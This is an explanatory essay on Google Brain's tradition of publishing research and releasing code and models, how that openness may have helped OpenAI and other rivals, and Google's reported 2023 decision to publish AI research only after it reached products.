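# Google Brain's open publishing and Google's 2023 turn toward sharing less AI research

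## What did Google Brain publish, and why did a company give it away?

Google Brain was Google's in-house deep learning research team from 2011 until April 2023. Google then merged it with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses large neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training on examples sets the strength of each connection, a number called a weight. A trained model is in practice a file of weights plus the code that runs it. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nearly all of them use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

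For most of those twelve years, Brain published its findings and gave away much of its software. In February 2023, three months after the start-up OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's AI chief Jeff Dean reportedly told his staff to hold back their papers. The Washington Post first reported this in May, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes the story's opening lines.

Brain began as a side project. Lewis-Kraus (2016) writes in *The Great A.I. Awakening* that Dean, an engineer at Google since 1999, ran into the Stanford professor Andrew Ng in an office kitchen early in 2011. Ng was consulting for Google and had started an experiment there with neural networks, called Project Marvin. Dean worked on it during the fifth of his working week that Google let employees spend outside their main job. The two brought in Greg Corrado, who had a background in neuroscience, and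 engineers soon began calling the project Google Brain. It grew into a team within Google Research, the company's research division, which Dean later led. Dean (2017) wrote in *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* that Brain's researchers set their own agendas and that a third of the team's papers that year had a co-author from another institution.

### What outsiders could take

Google Brain gave away papers, code and trained model weights. A paper describes a method, but outsiders must still implement it. Released code saves them that work, and released weights also save them the training, which is the expensive part for a large model.

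The two word2vec papers from 2013 were the most widely used of the early papers. Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Brain open-sourced the program the same year, so anyone could read, use and change the code. Dean's 2017 slides, *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*, list the release as the team's highlight for 2013. A company could run word2vec on its own documents and use the results to improve its search or sort its mail.

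Late in 2014, three Brain researchers published sequence-to-sequence learning, or seq2seq, in which a network reads one sequence (such as an English sentence) and produces another (its French translation). Anyone with enough paired sentences could now train a translator without writing grammar rules. In 2016, Google replaced the algorithms behind Google Translate with a system based on this work, and for some language pairs the new system closed up to 85% of the gap between the old one and human translators, according to Dean (2017), in *The Google Brain Team*. By then, competitors had been able to read the method for nearly two years.

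The Transformer paper followed in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly worked through a text one word at a time. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, which makes it much faster to train on many chips in parallel. At the start of 2021, Google Research wrote that much of the work on language, at Google and elsewhere, relied on Transformers. OpenAI's GPT models were Transformers too.

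The best-known software release was TensorFlow, a framework published in November 2015. Programmers use it to describe a neural network, train it across many processors and run it in a product or on a phone. Dean writes on his staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*, that he made the case for open-sourcing it. According to Google Research's *The Google Brain Team* (2018), people had downloaded it more than 10 million times by the end of 2017, for uses including sorting cucumbers, spotting sea cows in aerial photographs and identifying diseased cassava plants in Tanzania. Downloads had reached 160 million by its fifth anniversary in 2020. In 2018 Google released a second system, JAX, which takes ordinary numerical code in Python, works out the derivatives that training requires and runs the result on fast chips. Researchers outside the company used it for molecular dynamics, among other things.

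Google also released trained models. BERT, from 2018, is a Transformer already trained on a large body of plain text, and it set new records on 11 language tasks. Outsiders could fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on a modest set of labelled examples, to classify reviews or answer questions. They could do this for free on Google's own chips through Colab, the company's browser-based coding service, as Google Research noted in *Looking Back at Google’s Research Efforts in 2018* (2019). T5 followed in 2019 with code and weights. It treats every language task as turning one text into another, so a single model can translate, summarise and answer questions. Google was still releasing models this way in October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, when Google Research (2022) announced UL2 20B, an open-source language model.

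Google also gave away data, such as the roughly 9 million labelled pictures in Open Images, and computing time. Dean (2020), in *Google Research*, reported that more than 1,500 outside researchers had used Google's AI chips for free by the end of 2019.

### Counting the papers

Google's yearly reviews give paper counts, but only the early ones cover Brain alone. In 2016 the team had 27 papers accepted at ICML, NIPS and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. For 2017 Google (2018) counted 140 papers, more than 60 of them at those three. Google Research's *Google Brain Team's Mission* lists 23, 19 and 20 acceptances at the three conferences, a total of 62, which is consistent with that count. NIPS accepted 42% of the team's submissions, compared with a conference average of about 20%.

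From 2018 on, the reviews cover all of Google Research. Dean gave no total for 2019, but his figures for seven conferences add up to more than 430, though some include talks and workshops. For 2020 the division reported over 500 papers at leading conferences. For 2021 it reported over 750 papers, nearly 600 of them at leading conferences, and for 2022 it reported 2,400. Output is unlikely to have tripled in a year, so Google probably counted more broadly for 2022, but it did not explain how. It published the 2022 figure on 28 February 2023, the same month as Dean's reported instruction to hold papers back.

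The Washington Post's count looks far too low next to these numbers. The Post, as quoted on Slashdot, wrote that Dean's department had put out nearly 500 studies since 2019, citing Google Research's website. The division passed 500 in 2020 alone. The Post most likely counted only Brain's papers. Google's site listed those separately, and Dean directed his audience to the list in *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow*. Four years at Brain's 2017 rate would come to 560 papers, fairly close to the Post's figure. No source confirms this explanation, but either way the Post's figure is a poor measure of what Google as a whole published.

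### The reasons for giving it away

Officially, Google published for the same reasons a university does. Brain's mission page says that open dissemination is critical to a healthy exchange of ideas, which drives progress in the field. Google Research gave a slightly more practical reason on its publications page: publishing lets the company learn from other scientists as well as share with them. Google hoped that outsiders would help improve TensorFlow. The project had more than 570 contributors in 2016 and over 1,700 in 2018, including Google's own engineers.

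Sometimes publishing worked as intended, helping another company without noticeably hurting Google. Google researchers published a method for spreading requests evenly across servers. Engineers at the video site Vimeo found the paper, built the method into a widely used open-source program and cut one of their bandwidth loads by a factor of almost eight. It is harder to explain why a company would publish research close to its main business.

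The frankest answer is *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023) by Brian Lee, who worked at Brain on machine learning for smell. Lee wrote it in December 2022, as ChatGPT was spreading, and posted it in April 2023, after Google had laid him off and merged Brain with DeepMind. It is one former employee's reading of Google's motives, and he had no access to executives' decisions, but parts of it can be checked against what Google wrote at the time.

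Prestige comes first on his list. Google needed to hire several thousand machine learning engineers, and having a handful of famous researchers made that easier. Lee recalls that he had not even thought of applying to Apple, because it had no presence in the field. Individual researchers also had a reason to seek prestige, since for some time Google tied their promotions to recognition from outside the company. Consistent with this, Dean wrote in his review of 2016 that publication in top venues was an important way the team judged the quality of its work.

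Lee's next reason is that secrecy would not have lasted, because researchers can quit and take what they know with them. If a company can't keep an idea secret for long, it may as well publish it and get the credit.

The last reason, which he calls the catalyst theory, is commercial. Google has always wanted computers to handle language better, and publishing seq2seq and the Transformer set a whole field to work on that problem. Google stood to profit from whatever the field found, because few other companies had both the computing power and the products to bring such advances to a billion people.

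### Peacetime and wartime

The catalyst theory depends on who else can use the results. In what Lee calls peacetime, a company should spend money to grow the market as long as its own part grows by more than it spent. In wartime, it must also consider how much its competitor's part grows. Lee thought OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft had moved Google from peacetime to wartime, because Microsoft also had the customers and the computers, and he judged the theory "almost certainly dead at Google".

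Lee gives no figures, so these are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose a market yields $100 million a year, of which Google takes $60 million, a rival $10 million and everyone else $30 million. Publishing a piece of research costs Google $2 million and enlarges the market to $120 million. If everyone keeps the same share, Google takes in another $12 million and the rival another $2 million. Now suppose the rival is well placed to use the research and captures $15 million of the same $20 million growth, leaving Google only $5 million.

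| Invented example, $ million a year | Google's gain | Cost | Rival's gain | Net result, rival ignored | Net result, half the rival's gain counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak rival | 12 | 2 | 2 | +10 | +9 |
| Strong rival | 5 | 2 | 15 | +3 | −4.5 |

Even against the strong rival, publishing leaves Google $3 million richer. The result turns negative only when the rival's gain is counted against Google. That gain matters because a richer rival can later hire Google's staff and go after its customers. If *G* is Google's gain, *C* is the cost, *R* is the rival's gain and *w* is the share of *R* that Google expects to lose eventually, publishing pays when *G* − *C* − *wR* is above zero. This holds even if *w* is 1 with the weak rival, but only while *w* is below 0.2 with the strong one. A rival's arrival therefore makes publishing less worthwhile both by increasing *R* and by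 giving Google reason to raise *w*.

Lee's second reason weakens this conclusion. If departing staff would have carried half of the knowledge to the rival anyway, publishing accounts for only 7.5 of the rival's 15, and the break-even point for *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Secrecy then does little more than delay the rival. The delay is useful only if Google uses it to release a product, which Lee doubted it could do. He attributed Brain's loss of talent in large part to a feeling inside the company that Google was sitting on groundbreaking research.

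Lee uses TensorFlow as an example of how little a head start can be worth. Google had earlier described internal systems such as MapReduce, which splits huge computing jobs across thousands of machines, and Lee estimates that competitors needed five to ten years to produce workable copies. TensorFlow seemed to give Google a similar lead, and in 2016 it was the most popular machine learning project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within a few years, it was overtaken by PyTorch, a rival framework from Facebook that usually ran on Nvidia's chips rather than Google's. Lee attributes this to the field being too young to have real barriers to entry. He had taught himself enough in two years to blend in at Brain, and the number of researchers was growing by about a quarter every year. Google implicitly acknowledged PyTorch's rise in its review of 2020, noting that its cloud chips now supported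 PyTorch as well.

The episode counts against the hope that giving away the standard tool would keep Google ahead. It doesn't show that releasing TensorFlow was a mistake, because researchers would presumably have settled on another framework even sooner if Google had kept it private.

### What Google kept back before 2023

Brain was never open about everything, and Google as a whole was less open than Brain. Dean notes that the company published no papers on most aspects of the systems that crawl, index and serve Google Search, the core of its business. Google published a paper on its first AI chip in 2017, after using the chip in its data centres for more than two years. Every paper also needed approval through an internal publication review, in which Google checked for trade secrets, among other things.

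Google came to publish papers about its strongest language models without releasing the models themselves. In January 2020 Google Research (2020) presented Meena, a chatbot meant to be able to talk about anything. The researchers reported how sensible and specific people found its replies, and how the scores rose as the model grew, but they did not release it. For Meena's successor LaMDA, announced in 2021, Google published a paper and later offered a tightly limited public demonstration, but it did not release the weights. PaLM, in 2022, had 540 billion weights, and outsiders could not download it either, though its paper gave details down to the 6,144 chips used to train it. UL2, the open model of that autumn, had 20 billion. A well-funded competitor could learn a lot from the PaLM paper, but a university group without thousands of chips could make little use of it.

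A different kind of restriction applied to what researchers could say. Reuters reported on 23 December 2020 that Google had that year added a review for "sensitive topics"; the full report is in Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the review began in June. Researchers now had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the sorting of people by race, gender or politics. The list had dozens of topics, including China, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

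Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had altered or tried to alter. One was about systems that recommend content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation. The published version instead referred to promoting accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned YouTube. In the second paper, on translation, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The third showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. It was published after more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers, without a passage on the legal risks.

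Google declined to comment on the Reuters report. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, said that if researchers could not publish for reasons unrelated to proper peer review, "we're getting into a serious problem of censorship". Three papers is a small number compared with the 500 that Google Research presented that year, but Reuters had only the cases that insiders were willing to show it. The changes to all three protected Google's reputation or legal position and left in the technical findings, which a competitor would have wanted.

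Mitchell's co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had left Google earlier that month. She had written a paper on the risks of large language models with several Google colleagues and a researcher at the University of Washington, and Google asked her to withdraw it, as Fortune (2020) reported. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned the order not to publish, while Google says she resigned and that it accepted her resignation and sped it up. Dean told staff the paper fell short of the company's standards, and said publicly that it dwelt on possible harms without discussing the work under way to reduce them. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, with Gebru as one of its lead authors.

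## Did Google's openness arm OpenAI and other rivals?

Jeff Dean seems to have thought so. The Washington Post reported that he told staff in February 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* gives this worry as part of the reason for Google's new policy, but it relies on the Post's story and is not separate confirmation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the harshest version of the charge, arguing that Google had the researchers and computers to define the whole frontier of AI, and that by publishing the Transformer it immediately shared its advantage with every start-up and research group with similar interests.

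OpenAI's papers cite Google's research, so OpenAI clearly used it, but it is much harder to establish how far behind OpenAI would have been without it.

### From the Transformer to GPT-3

Google built the Transformer for translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe a network in two halves: an encoder that reads the English sentence and a decoder that writes the German one. Both rely on attention, which lets each word draw on the others. Take "The cup fell off the table and it broke". For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "it" with the key for each word and gets a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, perhaps 0.7 for "cup", 0.1 for "table" and the rest spread over the other words. The new representation of "it" is the average of all the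 values, weighted by those shares. In symbols:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values for the whole passage, *d* is the length of each key, and the softmax function turns scores into shares. A computer can compute this for all the words at once.

Academic researchers added attention to translation networks in 2014, but most of those networks still read one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues at Google showed that a network could translate using attention alone. Their larger model beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Training took three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips, and the researchers put their code online, so a start-up could easily afford to repeat the work.

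Seven months later, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, tried to make a Transformer write Wikipedia articles from source documents. They threw away the encoder. They joined the sources and the article into one long sequence, with a marker in between, and trained the decoder to predict each word from all the words before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product of next-word predictions:

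*p*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Dropping the encoder removed almost half the weights and helped the model handle long inputs. The two-part Transformer could not learn from inputs of 2,000 word pieces, while the decoder alone kept improving up to 4,000, where the chips ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues still trained on matched sources and articles, but a model that only predicts the next word can learn from any text.

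OpenAI used the design later that year for the first GPT. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes the model as a Transformer decoder and cites both Google papers for it. OpenAI first trained the model to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task, such as answering school exam questions. It beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks.

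Radford and colleagues also tested how much each ingredient mattered. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word, lowered the average score from 74.7 to 69.1. Keeping the Transformer but skipping the pre-training on books lowered it to 59.9. Google's design therefore added 5.6 points, and pre-training added 14.8. Pre-training made the larger difference, but it was not purely OpenAI's idea. Radford and colleagues name a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, who both worked at Google, among the closest forerunners. The test may also understate the Transformer's contribution, because it used a small model and the Transformer's great advantage is that it makes very large ones practical.

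From then on, the main change was size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues call their approach to GPT-3 a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of GPT-2. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the two designs as the same apart from their attention patterns. The training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

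| Year | Model | Company | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer (large version) | Google | 213 million |
| 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | about 100 million |
| 2018 | BERT | Google | about 300 million |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
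| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

The extra size gave GPT-3 a new use. A person could type a few examples of a task, and GPT-3 would continue the pattern without further training. On a trivia test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it beat every model that researchers had trained specifically for the test and that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

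At the end of 2019 Google was ahead of OpenAI in building large language models. Google's T5 had seven times as many weights as OpenAI's GPT-2, and Google had its own AI chips and data centres, so it could have been the first to try a much larger model. OpenAI did so instead, building a model sixteen times the size of T5 with help from Microsoft, its partner since 2019.

### What OpenAI added after GPT-3

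GPT-3 was better at continuing a text than at doing what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this. People ranked several answers from the model. OpenAI trained another network to predict those rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. Human judges preferred a model of 1.3 billion weights trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When the models were the same size, the judges preferred the new version 85% of the time. This method also came partly from Google's parent company, whose DeepMind researchers had developed an early version with OpenAI researchers in 2017.

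OpenAI's other addition was to let the public use the result. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to *Pathways to AGI*.

Google's papers saved OpenAI time, but nobody can say how much. If Google had kept the Transformer secret, OpenAI would have started from a weaker design, and larger models would have cost more to train. But other groups were already working on the same problem. In 2017 Facebook researchers published a translation network that also processed words in parallel. It scored 25.2 on an English-to-German test, compared with 28.4 for the large Transformer. Someone would probably have closed that gap within a few years.

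There is better evidence that Google's research helped rivals other than OpenAI. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) examined the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023 and counted which of 26 innovations from industry each one used. Six of the models came from outside Google and DeepMind, and their makers included Meta, Baidu and Huawei. None was OpenAI's, because the company had disclosed too little about its latest models. The study found 55 uses of Google's innovations, 19 of OpenAI's and 13 of Meta's. Each company's innovations averaged about four uses, so Google led because it had produced more of them. Cottier and colleagues warn that their choice of innovations is somewhat arbitrary.

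### The chatbots Google held back

A company can publish an idea and still be the first to sell it. Google had working chatbots before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes what happened, based on accounts from current and former employees. Daniel De Freitas, who started the Meena project, and Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, asked Google to let outside researchers try their chatbot. They also tried to add it to Google Assistant and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down several times, at least once because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a chatbot company.

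People close to these decisions explain them differently. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, told a Stanford audience in December 2025 that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough or put enough computing power behind it, and that it was "too scared" to bring chatbots to people because they say dumb things. OpenAI "ran with it", he said (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later ran Microsoft's AI division, has said that Google was protecting its revenue. He had become a competitor, but the employees in the Fox Business story also described executives as wary of the risk to search advertising, which brought in most of the parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022.

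In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, published in February 2025, Dean recalled that many Google employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic. He said Google misjudged such systems because it viewed them as a search company would, and by that standard they got too many facts wrong. Google did not appreciate how useful they could be for things nobody asks a search engine to do, such as drafting a note to a vet.

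These explanations are compatible, and all of them attribute the missed chance to Google's own decisions. Brin's account deserves particular weight because he criticised his own company when blaming the papers would have been more comfortable. *Pathways to AGI* also treats publishing without releasing products as a regular habit at Google. Its suggestion that the industry would now be unrecognisable if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021 is too confident. LaMDA's developers were still struggling with invented answers in 2023, and a bad launch could have ended like that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into expressing support for Hitler.

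### The people who left

Brin also pointed out that "our people like Ilya" went to OpenAI to do this work. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the 2014 paper on seq2seq, Brain's translation method, with two colleagues. He left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he co-wrote the first GPT paper and the GPT-3 paper. Dario Amodei, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and later co-founded Anthropic, had worked at Google Brain too.

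Sutskever left Google about a year and a half before the Transformer paper came out, so he could not have taken the design with him. OpenAI got it from the paper. He could bring experience with networks that turn one text into another and a conviction that bigger ones would work better, neither of which a publication policy could have kept inside Google.

The Transformer's eight authors knew the design firsthand, and all of them eventually left Google. cur.at (2023) reported that by mid-2023 many of the main contributors to Google's best-known AI papers had gone to competitors such as OpenAI or started their own companies. Łukasz Kaiser, who worked on both the Transformer and the Wikipedia paper, went to OpenAI in 2021. Most of these departures came after GPT-3, too late to explain OpenAI's early progress, but they support Brian Lee's point that employees take ideas with them when they leave,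 whether or not a company publishes.

Shazeer's career shows how much companies will pay for such people. In 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion to bring him back along with part of his Character team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. He became one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days after that news, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structure, said he was joining Anthropic. Axios notes that researchers at this level bring more than what is in papers and code. They know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and other scientists follow them. Google was publishing less by then, but both men still left. Dean has told The Logic that the poaching of researchers is not slowing AI's advance, but his claim is about the whole field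 and reveals little about what Google loses.

### What Google learned from OpenAI

Google also gained from OpenAI's papers. BERT came out a few months after the first GPT and used the same two stages of training. Google's researchers made one version of BERT the same size as GPT to compare the two. Cottier and colleagues credit OpenAI with prompting by example and with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests. Google used both with PaLM. In 2020 OpenAI published rules for how performance improves with a model's size, data and computing power. DeepMind corrected them two years later, finding that developers should train smaller models on more text.

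This exchange makes it harder to estimate how much openness hurt Google. If Google had stopped publishing in 2017, OpenAI might have stopped sooner too, and Google would have had to work out more for itself.

### Do they regret it?

Shazeer and Dean have both said no. When Dwarkesh Patel asked in the 2025 interview whether Google should have kept the Transformer to itself, Shazeer replied that the world is "not a fixed pie" and that he expected enormous growth in wealth and health. He also thought Google had probably needed to see other companies succeed to understand how large the opportunity was. He added that Google was doing well too and now published a little less.

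Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had worked under Jeff Dean at Google, asked him the question at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Dean said "No", according to Jacobs in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*.

Both men were senior Google employees when they spoke, and by then Google's models were again among the best. They might have answered more frankly in early 2023. Still, Dean's "No" is consistent with what he reportedly told staff that year, since he could believe both that OpenAI had benefited from Google's papers and that publishing them had been right.

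### Was it good for everyone else?

Google's openness may have hurt the company but helped the world, or the reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines how openness affects the world. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term, because more people can use an idea once it is public and others can build on it sooner. Openness also makes it less likely that one company or government will control advanced AI and keep the benefits.

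Bostrom worried most about the period when very powerful AI arrives. Suppose the leading developer is two years ahead and discovers a safety problem that takes six months to fix. It can stop to fix the problem and still be first. If openness about science and code has cut its lead to two months, stopping means losing the race, so it may press on. Bostrom saw much less danger in sharing safety methods, since these help whoever is ahead. He also thought that whether openness is good might depend on whose interests count. People alive today gain more from getting AI's benefits early, while future generations have more at stake in avoiding a disaster.

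Something like this happened on a small scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had held back its chatbots partly on safety grounds, but in February 2023 it announced Bard and said it wanted testers to have the chatbot even if it was not perfect. ChatGPT forced the change, and Google's published research had helped make OpenAI possible. Sutskever came to share the worry. In 2023 he said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its own research so openly, because AI would one day be too powerful for that.

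Bostrom's argument is a weaker objection to publishing the Transformer paper than to publishing a comparable advance now. In 2017 no company was close to building the kind of system he had in mind, and Google would probably have lost any lead it gained from secrecy long before it could use that lead to slow down for safety. The paper's lasting effect was to help many companies reach the frontier, which makes a monopoly less likely but an agreement to slow down harder.

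## What did Google decide in early 2023, and how do we know?

According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean told Google's research division at a meeting in February 2023 that it would share papers only after the lab work had become products. If that is right, Google decided to publish later and more selectively, but not to stop publishing. Nearly everything known about the announcement comes from this one article, published on 4 May 2023, which relied on two unnamed sources. The events around the meeting are better documented.

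| Date | Event | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Public launch |
| December 2022 | Google declares a "code red" | Press reports, partly from internal memos |
| From December 2022 | Google reviews its language-model researchers' papers more strictly | Washington Post |
| 20 January 2023 | Google's parent company announces about 12,000 job cuts | Company announcement |
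| February 2023 | Dean tells staff that products come before papers | Washington Post, from two unnamed people |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 without its size or training details | OpenAI's own report |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges Brain with DeepMind | Company announcement |
| 4 May 2023 | The Post reports on the February meeting, and a Google engineer's memo leaks | Publication |

### From ChatGPT to the February meeting

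Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the excitement over OpenAI's image generator was "a little bit annoying sometimes", because Google had developed much of the technology. But he said the company was not in it for the clicks and led the field in publishing research that others could build on. By the time *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reported these remarks, Google had told one of its AI teams to make a response to ChatGPT its priority.

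Google's rush to respond to ChatGPT had begun in December. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, held meetings on AI strategy, and the company asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* relays a New York Times report that Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products until a conference in May. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but he did not deny that someone had, according to Fortune (2023).

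The Post dates the stricter review of language-model papers to the same month. If that date is right, Google first restricted the researchers whose work was closest to ChatGPT, then widened the restrictions two months later.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's CEO, was also publicly questioning open publication a month before Dean's meeting. In Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, published on 12 January 2023, he said the field had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read others' research without contributing any. Time took him to be suggesting that AI's culture of open publishing might soon have to end. DeepMind and Brain had the same parent company but were still separate, so he was not stating Brain's policy.

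### What the rule would mean in practice

Dean made the announcement at the research division's quarterly meeting, the Post reported. He justified it by pointing to OpenAI's use of Google's papers.

Suppose a Brain team found a way to halve the cost of running a chatbot. Under the old practice, the team would write a paper and put it online after internal review, and a competitor could start copying the method that week. Under the reported rule, which applies Brian Lee's "wartime" reasoning, Google would build the method into its own chatbot before releasing the paper. If this work took eight months, Google would have an eight-month head start.

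It is less clear what would happen to research that may never become a product, such as a mathematical proof, a failed experiment or a study of the harm that chatbots do. The Post's wording could mean that Google would never publish these papers, or that the rule would not apply to them because Google would have no head start to protect. The second reading is more likely, because Google's researchers went on presenting large numbers of papers at conferences.

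### How good is the evidence?

The two people who described the meeting spoke anonymously. Fox Business calls them "familiar with the meeting", so they may not have attended it. The Post also interviewed 11 current and former employees, but for a wider story about how Google had reorganised itself to launch AI products faster, so they cannot all be counted as witnesses to what Dean said.

The reply the Post quoted from Google was about how the company reviews AI launches, and it neither confirmed nor denied a change in the rules for papers. No text of the rule has become public, and no Google executive is known to have confirmed the February announcement on the record.

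Other outlets covered the story without adding evidence, so their articles don't independently confirm it. Fox Business asked Google and OpenAI for comment but printed no reply from either. The Swedish site Feber ran a short item, *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements*, which credits the Post.

There are still good reasons to believe the core of the report. Dean was speaking to a whole division, so many people could have contradicted a false account. Later public statements by Google's leaders also fit the report. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Noam Shazeer said Google now published "a little less", and Dean described how the company decides what to publish. It might never publish techniques it considers "super critical". It puts others into products first, then publishes either a full paper or a lighter account without some details. It publishes the rest openly. Dean's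 example of the product-first approach was low-light photography on Pixel phones, which Google released as a feature before publishing the research paper.

The middle group matches what the Post reported. But Dean was describing case-by-case decisions two years later, while the Post had described a general rule. Google may have relaxed the rule in between, or the Post's sources may have made the instruction sound stricter than it was. Google launched the camera feature in 2018, before ChatGPT, so one part of the company was already releasing products before publishing the research behind them. In 2023 Google applied that practice to AI research more widely.

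Hassabis was more direct about the motive in January 2026. He said that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

The best first-hand account from a named researcher is by Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend machine learning systems. He joined Brain in 2018 and left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years, and that he had managed to publish only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He wanted research on security flaws to be open by default, and papers to be free of publicity language and legalistic hedging.

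Carlini confirms that approval became harder, but he does not mention the February meeting or a requirement to wait for products. His complaints are partly about the wording of papers, which Google's reviewers were already changing in 2020. The evidence makes it very likely that Google tightened publication around 2023. It is much less certain how strictly Dean put it or which papers he meant.

### How the staff took it

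The Post reported both approval and worry at the meeting. Some researchers feared that others would publish the same discovery while they waited. Credit in science usually goes to whoever publishes first, so a researcher whose paper is held back for a year can lose it to someone else. The delay would benefit Google but could hurt its researchers' reputations.

Employees also feared that Google would use the new limits to bury papers critical of its technology. The 2020 dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper gave them some reason for this fear. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter afterward, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Relations had not fully recovered by 2022. Alex Hanna, a former member of the AI ethics team, told Tech Brew (2022) that approval was "arbitrary" and that a paper's reception depended heavily on which reviewer it got. Google declined to say whether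 it had changed the process. A product-first rule could make the problem worse, because a manager could hold back an awkward paper for commercial reasons without objecting to its findings.

The Post reported that some researchers resigned over the limits. Interviews with 11 people can show that these reactions existed, but not how common each was in a division of thousands.

### OpenAI withheld more

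A few weeks after Dean's meeting, OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, and how it had assembled the data and trained the model. Three years earlier, it had published the number of weights in GPT-3.

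OpenAI did confirm that GPT-4 was a Transformer and that it had used human feedback to adjust it. It also published exam results and explained how it had predicted part of the model's performance in advance. Its researchers trained much smaller models and fitted a curve to their errors:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the researchers choose to fit the smaller models' results. They accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing. But their chart shows computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so outsiders can see that the method worked without learning how much computing GPT-4 took.

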